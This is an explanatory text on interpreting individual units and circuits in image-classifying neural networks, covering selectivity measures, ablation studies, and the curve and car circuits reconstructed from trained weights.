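The team also used the pool5 units to mark objects in SUN photographs and compared the marked regions with the human outlines. They plotted the results for each object and called the performance of many units "very high". The network classifies the scene in the same pass, so it can recognise a bedroom and roughly locate the bed without having been trained on labels for beds.

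### Perfect top images, most lamps missed

The workers saw only the images at the top of a unit's ranking. Suppose a unit gives these activations for ten images, six of which show lamps:

| Image | Activation | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside lamp, lit | 10 | Floor lamp | 0 |
| Bedside lamp, lit | 7 | Hanging lamp | 0 |
| Full moon | 4 | Bed | 0 |
| Street lamp | 1 | Chair | 0 |
| Desk lamp, off | 0 | Window | 0 |

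Someone who sees the top two images will call this unit a lamp detector with a precision of 100%, but it has detected only two of the six lamps. A lower threshold would add the street lamp, but also the moon, and the other three lamps don't activate the unit at all.

Other measures use all ten images. One is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience:

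$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation for the class and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its average for everything else. The lamps average 3 and the others 1, so the index is 0.5. The index can be misleadingly high or low. A unit that responded only to a single lamp would score 1, the maximum. If every activation in the table were 100 higher, the ranking would be the same, but the index would fall to 0.01.

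Another measure is maximum informedness. Informedness is the share of lamps the unit accepts plus the share of other things it rejects, minus 1, and the maximum is its value at the best threshold. For this unit, that threshold lies between 4 and 7, where the unit accepts a third of the lamps and rejects everything else, giving a maximum of 0.33.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied such measures to over 5,000 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit in layer 6 seemed to detect Monarch butterflies:

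| Measure | Invented lamp unit | Monarch unit |
|---|---|---|
| Top images that show the object | 2 of 2 | 59 of 60 |
| Share of all such objects among those top images | 33% | 5% |
| Class selectivity | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The 59 butterflies at the top are a small fraction of the 1,241 in the collection, and 72 of the others don't activate the unit at all. No unit in the network responded more strongly to every image of one class than to all images of other classes. Another Monarch unit, in layer 7, came closest, with 8% of the Monarch images ranked above every image of other classes.

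Gale and colleagues also report that over 99% of the images above the threshold with the highest informedness are not Monarchs. That share is so high mostly because Monarchs are rare, at about one photograph in 580. A unit that accepted 94% of the Monarchs and only 12% of the other photographs would have an informedness of 0.82. It would accept about 1,170 Monarchs and 86,000 other photographs, so about 99% of its acceptances would be wrong. Le's face unit had the same problem with ordinary YouTube frames.

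Their measure of precision is also stricter than the one from 2014. They counted how many of the top 60 images had the same ImageNet label, instead of asking people for a common theme. A unit that responded to every dog and nothing else would score poorly, because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds.

The measures often gave conflicting results for the same unit. In layer 7, 1,487 units had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision that high. The unit with the highest selectivity, 0.94, had only 11 images of one class among its top 100.

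The Bristol team tested two later scene networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, rather than the one from 2014. They showed 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them with buses, to units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. Buses appeared in 53 of the 100 photographs that most strongly activated the best unit in VGG-16, and in 41 of the 100 for the best unit in GoogLeNet. Both figures are below 75%, but 100 photographs chosen at random would include a bus only about a quarter of the time. The units clearly respond to something more common in buses than in other things.

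### The same units under a lenient and a strict test

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested whether top images make units look more selective than they are. They used AlexNet fine-tuned for R-CNN and 105 labelled parts of objects, such as wheels and horses' heads.

In the lenient test, people looked at the ten images of each class that most activated a unit and said whether the active regions showed the same thing. By this test, the network had units for 59 of the 105 parts. The strict test measured how well units detected each part across all the images, and counted a part if the average precision was above 30%. Only 34 parts passed, although the researchers had made the test easier by correcting the position and size of each detected region, combining the best set of units for each part, and using photographs from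 the network's own training set.

False alarms were the main weakness. For 71 of the parts, some combination of units detected more than half of the examples, but many of these combinations also responded to other things. The study also supports one of the MIT team's findings, since parts had a lower mean average precision in an AlexNet trained on scenes (18.1%) than in one trained on ImageNet (23.2%).

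### How many units it takes to recognise a class

A unit can miss most lamps if other units respond to the rest. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) asked how many units a network needs to recognize a class. They started from the idea in neuroscience of a "grandmother cell", which responds only to one's grandmother. A cat cell of this kind would have to respond strongly to all cats and only to cats. The researchers pointed out that a unit's top ten images can't show this, even if all ten are of cats.

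They took the 256 pool5 units of a close copy of AlexNet and scored each one by how well its activation alone picked out a class among the labelled boxes of PASCAL VOC. Units resembling grandmother cells existed for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. They then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the top few. These are the numbers of units needed to reach half, and 90%, of the full average precision:

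| Class | Half | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Most classes therefore depend on a group of units, and different classes mostly use different groups. A better way of choosing units might need fewer of them, since the units with the largest weights may duplicate one another. Newly trained classifiers also can't show what AlexNet's own upper layers use, which was also a limitation of the R-CNN team's comparison of layers.

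### Removing one unit at a time

Zhou's team found that units respond to objects, but a network could have a unit that responds to beds and not use its output in the upper layers. Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a unit. Researchers set the unit's activation to zero for every image, leave all the weights unchanged, and count how many answers become wrong.

Morcos and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor indicator of its importance to the network. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and the damage from removing a unit had a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. They warned that studying highly selective units might mislead people about how networks work.

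Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the damage shows up in particular classes. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it can't be seen in the overall figure. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

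Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because with 200 test photographs per class, some classes will get worse by chance. The 2018 team controlled for this by rotating the layer, removing one random direction, rotating the layer back, and again picking the worst class. The losses were smaller than those from removing single units. This result adds to the earlier comparison of units with random directions, which had measured only what the directions respond to.

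They also tested whether knowing what a unit responds to helps predict the damage. They trained a simple classifier on three networks to predict, from each unit's overlap with labelled concepts, which of 365 classes would suffer most. It was right for 39% of the units in two other networks. A description that supports such predictions is more useful than one that only fits the unit's top images.

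In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered for recognizing a class in the training photographs, then removed groups of units and tested the network on new photographs. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The scores below are the average of the share of ski resort photographs the network labels as ski resorts and the share of other photographs it does not, so guessing gives 50%.

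| Units removed | Ski resort against other places |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other classes gave similar results. If each class has 20 important units out of 512, an average unit is important for about 14 classes, as one would expect of units that detect snow or beds.

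The same units helped explain an adversarial example. When the researchers altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, the snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active. Units for beds, heads and sofas became active in places where there were none.

Ablation shows whether a trained network uses a selective unit, but not whether the network had to learn one, as Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). The upper layers developed with the bed unit in place, and a network trained differently might recognise bedrooms without one. In the 2018 study, for example, applying dropout to the fifth layer during training made the loss of any one unit much less damaging and left fewer units that matched a concept, while accuracy was only 2% lower. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training to see what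 networks do without it. In a follow-up, they found that less selective networks handled naturally degraded images better, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020).

### Facts and the word "detector"

Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is "a terminological point", and much of the dispute is about this. Bau and colleagues call one unit in their scene network an aeroplane detector. Its balanced accuracy on ImageNet photographs, which is the average of the share of aeroplanes it accepts and the share of other things it rejects, is 85.6%. Gale and colleagues refuse to call the Monarch unit a detector, although its informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a higher balanced accuracy of 91%.

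The MIT and Bristol teams also broadly agree that removing a selective unit tends to reduce accuracy most on the matching classes, a result the Bristol team mention and accept. The finding that a single unit misses many objects of the kind it detects doesn't contradict the MIT team, who had said in 2014 that each lamp unit prefers one type of lamp.

There is still disagreement over what a unit's label shows about it. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection identified the unit that overlapped most with buses, but none of the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most contained a bus. The overlap score came from a different collection of images, so both results can be correct, but the label "bus detector" would not have predicted which ImageNet photographs activated the unit most.

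The two sides also disagree about what the units respond to. Gale's team think that the Monarch unit responds to unknown features that are merely more common in Monarchs, while the MIT researchers describe their units as detecting the objects themselves. Ablation can't show which view is right. The images that most activated a pillow detector would also be full of beds, and removing it would also harm recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels. To tell it from a bed detector, one could show the unit beds without pillows and pillows without beds, or work out from its weights which patterns in the layer below activate it.

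## Car and curve detectors explained from their weights, 2020–2021

In 2013 nobody could work out, from the weights of a unit in the middle of AlexNet, which patterns in the layer below activate it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, worked this out for several units of GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in the 2014 ImageNet contest, which they call InceptionV1. GoogLeNet is only two years newer than AlexNet, but the team, at the AI company OpenAI, had better pictures of what units respond to and had spent thousands of hours studying single units.

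*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) divides the work into two steps. The first is to find out what each unit responds to, which is like naming the variables in a computer program. The second is to read the weights between the named units. Researchers can skip the first step only for the first layer, because its inputs are pixels. Deeper in the network, a weight of 0.3 between two units becomes meaningful to a reader only once the units are identified, for example as a wheel unit and a car unit. Olah and colleagues call a group of units and the weights connecting them a circuit.

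### Windows above, wheels below

One unit in the later half of the network responds to cars. It receives input from units in the layer below that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Each of these connections is a small grid of weights, one for each position the car unit's filter covers. The earlier unit's activity at a position raises the car unit's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

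The wheel unit has positive weights at the bottom of the grid and negative weights at the top, and the window unit has the reverse. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses the car unit as an example of selectivity that comes from subtraction as well as excitation.

A grid with three heights is enough to see how this works. The weights here are invented, with the signs for windows and wheels as in the real unit:

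| Position | Windows | Car body | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Middle | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −2 | +1 | +2 |

The bias is −3, and each part has an activation of 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere. The sums below list the contributions of windows, body and wheels in that order, then the bias. The last column repeats the calculation with every negative weight in the table set to zero.

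| Image | Sum | Activation | Without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 + 1 + 2 − 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Car upside down | −2 + 1 − 2 − 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrapyard, all parts at every height | 0 + 2 + 0 − 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bicycle | 0 + 0 + 2 − 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle under a house window | 2 + 0 + 2 − 3 | 1 | 1 |

Without the negative weights, a scrapyard would activate the unit more than a car does. The methods of 2013 would probably have missed this difference. The top images would be cars with or without those weights, unless the collection had photographs of scrapyards. A deconvnet wouldn't help either, because its pictures don't show what would have suppressed the unit.

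One can also predict a mistake from the weights, before anyone has found a photograph that causes it. The unit should respond weakly to a bicycle under a house window. Such predictions are the main thing this account adds to a set of top images, which shows only photographs already run through the network.

Explaining the car unit from its weights also helps with the dispute over whether such units detect objects or only features common in them. If Olah's team named the inputs correctly, the car unit does something in between, responding to certain parts in a certain arrangement that cars nearly always have and that occasionally appears in other scenes.

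The published weights are slightly simplified. Many of the units that "Zoom In" discusses are connected through two steps with a ReLU in between, and "Zoom In" multiplies the weights of the two steps together as though the ReLU were absent. Suppose the first step computes $\max(0,a-b)$ and the second multiplies the result by 1, so the combined weights are +1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, the combined weights give −1, but the network gives 0. The signs of the combined weights are still a good guide, but their sizes may be misleading when something strongly inhibits the first step.

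### Car signals in dog units

In the next layer, the car unit most strongly affects several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than a more refined car unit. Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network had already separated cars from everything else and then mixed them with dogs again.

"Zoom In" explains the mixing of cars and dogs in single units by superposition, the storing of more features than there are units. Cars and dogs rarely fill the same part of a photograph, so a later layer can usually tell from the other activations which of the two is present, and the network saves a unit. The weights support part of this explanation by showing that the mixing happens after a dedicated car unit exists, so it can't be because the network failed to tell cars from dogs. The network may mix them in order to save units, but this is a guess, which the toy models of Elhage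 and colleagues later made more plausible.

This makes it harder to trace the car signal to the final scores, because a weight from a unit that responds to dogs and cars could matter for dogs, for cars or for both. Olah's team point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The clean car unit has a readable explanation mostly because of the units that feed into it.

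### Ten units that respond to curves

The same group studied a simpler kind of unit much more thoroughly. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten units in an earlier layer, each of which responds to curves at its own orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. These units make a good test case because anyone can draw curves to specification, and the layer is close enough to the pixels that researchers can follow every connection back to the image.

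| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | Always curves, even when the search had to produce varied images |
| Rotating a photograph | The unit's activation fades and that of the next orientation's unit rises |
| Drawn curves | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs |
| Drawn angles | Weaker activations, which grow as the corner becomes rounder |
| Changing colour or filling in the shape | Little effect |
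| Units in the next layer | Those for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve units |

Each of these tests has a weakness that another makes up for. Activation maximisation can miss a second thing that excites a unit. In photographs, curves are parts of objects, so a unit may be responding to something else about the object. For example, many of the photographs that most excite one of the ten units are of clocks. Drawing a curve on a plain background tests the unit's response to the curve without the object.

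Cammarata also labelled over 800 image patches by hand for one unit, without seeing the activations. He sampled the patches evenly from strong inhibition to strong excitation, whereas the workers in the 2014 study of scene units saw only the 60 images that activated each unit most. He sorted the patches into curves in the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images without a curve. Strong activations came almost entirely from the first two groups.

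But the unit is active in about 11% of cases, usually only weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in most of the patches that activate it weakly. The team therefore weighted each patch by its activation. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 on each of 90 patches and 10 on each of another 10, those 10 patches supply 100 of the total 190, or 53%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the unit's total activation.

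Cammarata and colleagues suspect labelling errors in the 45% that appeared to come from something other than curves. After hundreds of curves, the labeller began to see afterimages and couldn't tell faint curves from illusions. To look for missed curves, they multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight, which gave its contribution to the unit's value. They then computed pictures from the largest contributions, and these often showed a faint curve where the labeller had marked none. They even call the unit "a superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

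That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. The layer below consists partly of units for lines and smaller curves, so a picture computed from them may contain a curve even if the photograph has only a few unrelated edges. Having a second person label the same patches would have been a better check. The drawn curves are more convincing, but tiny changes in their orientation or curvature, barely visible to a person, shifted the activation by several standard deviations. "This unit responds to curves" therefore summarises the unit's behaviour well but is a poor guide to its exact activation. The adversarial examples of 2013 had shown the same problem in whole networks.

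*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) returned to the same unit, which it calls a "purported" curve detector, and separated the positive and negative shares. Plain patches of colour have almost no shares of either kind. Other patches have large shares of both, sometimes from different parts of the image and sometimes from the same place. Shares of +50 and −50 give the same total as a blank wall. A list of activations doesn't show this difference, but anyone predicting what happens when something covers half of the patch needs to know about it.

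### How the network combines lines into a curve

Knowing that a unit responds to curves doesn't explain how its weights produce that response. According to Olah and colleagues, the curve units get most of their input from line units and from smaller, cruder "early" curve units in the layer below. The grid of weights from an early curve unit to a full one with the same orientation has a band of positive weights in the shape of the curve itself, with zeros or small negative weights around it. In effect, the full unit responds to short pieces with the right direction at each point along the curve. The weights from early units with the opposite orientation are negative along the same band.

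An arch is a convenient example, with three short lines in place of a smooth band. The line should rise on the left, run flat in the middle and fall on the right (again with invented weights):

| Direction of the line | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flat | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Falling | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With a bias of −1, an arch gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A flat line gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, and so does a bowl, which falls, runs flat and rises. The ReLU sets both to zero. A pointed roof has a rising line on the left and a falling one on the right but no flat piece between them, so it gives 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1. The real curve units also respond to angles, but more weakly than to curves.

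A bowl detector needs the same weights in a different arrangement, with falling on the left and rising on the right. The ten real units are related in the same way, with the pattern of weights turning as the preferred curve turns. This makes the explanation much shorter, because anyone who understands one unit can largely derive the other nine. Nobody had set up the training procedure to use the same design ten times, and it's hard to see how such a regular pattern could arise by chance.

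### Writing the weights by hand

The best test of such an explanation is to build the detector from it. Anyone who understands edges can write the nine weights of the filter for the white post in the six-by-six example. Olah describes a small Python program that does the equivalent for curves, filling in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, from simple edges up to the curve detectors. The programmer worked from the team's understanding of the circuit and did not copy the trained weights.

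*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) finds that the hand-written units respond to drawn curves in much the same way as the learned ones, across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, which can be written by hand only because simple rules generate them, such as "positive along the curve, negative for the opposite direction" and "rotate the pattern for the next unit".

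This is a far stricter test than asking people to guess which of two photographs excites a unit more. A person might pass the guessing test with a vague idea such as "roundish things", but that isn't enough to set 50,000 numbers. The OpenAI team wrote only an early part of a recogniser, whereas Quoc Le had tried and failed in 2013 to write features for a paper shredder. Still, the team's result shows that people can recover from a trained network a design they had not managed to invent themselves.

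The drawn curves are an easy case, however. The learned units also cope with the colours and textures of real photographs, far better than the hand-written ones do. So the rules behind the program describe the core of the learned method but leave out part of what makes it useful. Some of what is missing may lie in the many smaller weights whose role the team say they don't understand. Ignoring these weights may not be safe, since many small effects can add up, as they do in adversarial examples.

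Olah and colleagues saw similar curve units in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on images of places. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the circuits in detail. If the similarity holds up under closer comparison, AlexNet's weights have contained a readable method for finding curves since 2012.

### Changing a circuit and predicting the result

The group also described a four-layer circuit, deeper in the network than the curve detectors, that responds to dogs' heads. One set of units detects heads that face left, a mirrored set detects heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units then respond to a head facing in either direction. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this arrangement, since the network could have used a cruder method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts.

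The circuit implies that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck should make the network worse at recognizing animals that face right, but not those that face left. Olah reports that removing the unit did cause right-facing animals to be misclassified. When Zhou's team removed units in 2018, they could partly predict which class the network would recognize less well. With this circuit, researchers can use the weights to predict which photographs within a class will be affected, which a label such as "dog head unit" would not have suggested.

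Olah and colleagues treat such predictions as the main argument for their approach. It's hard to say anything both precise and true about a whole network, but editing a weight can show that a claim about a small circuit is false. They accept that such claims are limited in scope. A correct account of the curve units, for example, doesn't explain any of the network's answers.

### How much of the network they could explain

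By Olah's count in 2020, the team understood "quite well" what about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units respond to, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Far fewer units had their weights explained as thoroughly as those of the curve detectors. On another slide he wrote that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network", and he proposed completely understanding just one as a challenge.

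The ten curve units also took the team months to study, rather than the week they had planned. They write that they understood the basics at first glance and spent most of the extra time on details and new techniques, though descriptions formed at first glance sometimes turn out to be wrong.

A more serious objection concerns the choice of examples. Two neighbouring layers with 500 units each have 250,000 pairs of units. If only one pair in 10,000 had a neat pattern of weights by chance, someone who checked every pair would still find 25 of them. "Zoom In" presents three circuits that its authors found striking, but gives no count of those they looked at and couldn't explain. The evidence for the curve units answers this objection, since the same pattern recurs in all ten and a copy built from the rules works. There is much less evidence for the explanation of the car unit.

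The team also found a feature that none of them had thought of beforehand. Some early units at first made no sense to them, but turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This contrast often marks the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. This feature, too, comes in a family of orientations.

The weakest part of the explanation is the naming of the inputs. The claim that "wheels excite the car unit at the bottom" depends on evidence that the wheel unit responds to wheels, and for the higher layers this evidence consists largely of synthetic images and the photographs that excite a unit most. Olah uses the synthetic images to settle whether a unit responds to a dog's whole head or just its snout. Geirhos and colleagues later found that this same network processes such images differently from photographs in most of its layers. If the "wheel"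 unit really responds to any dark ring, the car unit will also respond to windows above a pair of tyre swings, and the car unit's weights alone won't reveal this. One could trace the wheel unit's own weights, then those of its inputs, and so on down to the pixels. The team did this for curves, but the car unit is several layers higher, and each extra layer adds more units to name, some of which respond to several unrelated things.

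### Attempts to go further

Those mixed units hindered the original project, as Gorton notes, and sparse autoencoders have since recovered some of the curve detectors that seemed to be missing. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* disputes the usual "composition-by-parts" account, in which a curve unit combines lines, an eye unit combines curves, and a rabbit unit combines units for ears, eyes and legs. The paper stresses what inhibits a unit. The car unit partly supports this criticism, since a list of the parts that excite it wouldn't distinguish a car from a scrapyard. But Olah and colleagues had also published the negative weights, so the objection applies mainly to simplified retellings of their work.

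Reading circuits by hand is too slow for a whole network, so *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* automates the search. For each image category, a program removes the connections that matter little to the category's output unit. A score called circuit substitution accuracy measures how well the remaining circuit does the unit's original job. Half of the circuits needed no more than 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score.

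The researchers report that the score rises at first as the program removes connections. The typical circuit peaked at 188% of the full network's score, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that a circuit for a single category doesn't need to. This seems plausible, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that the circuit works as the full network does. A circuit for cars that has lost its connections from competing pathways might recognise cars very well without showing how the network chooses between a car and a bus.

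The circuits for different categories also shared anywhere from under 1% to over 99% of their connections. When two circuits share nearly all their connections, the few that differ presumably distinguish the categories, and would be a good place for a person to start reading. Automation finds the connections but doesn't label the units at either end. For comparison, 5% of AlexNet's weights would be about 3 million.

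Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) question whether the effort is worthwhile in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, and point out that people have tried to trace the units and circuits behind AI systems' behaviour for over a decade. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving such work a lower priority. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for doing more of it and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The work on curve detectors can support either side, because researchers showed that a person can read and rewrite part of a trained image network, but they spent months on ten units that respond to one of the simplest shapes.
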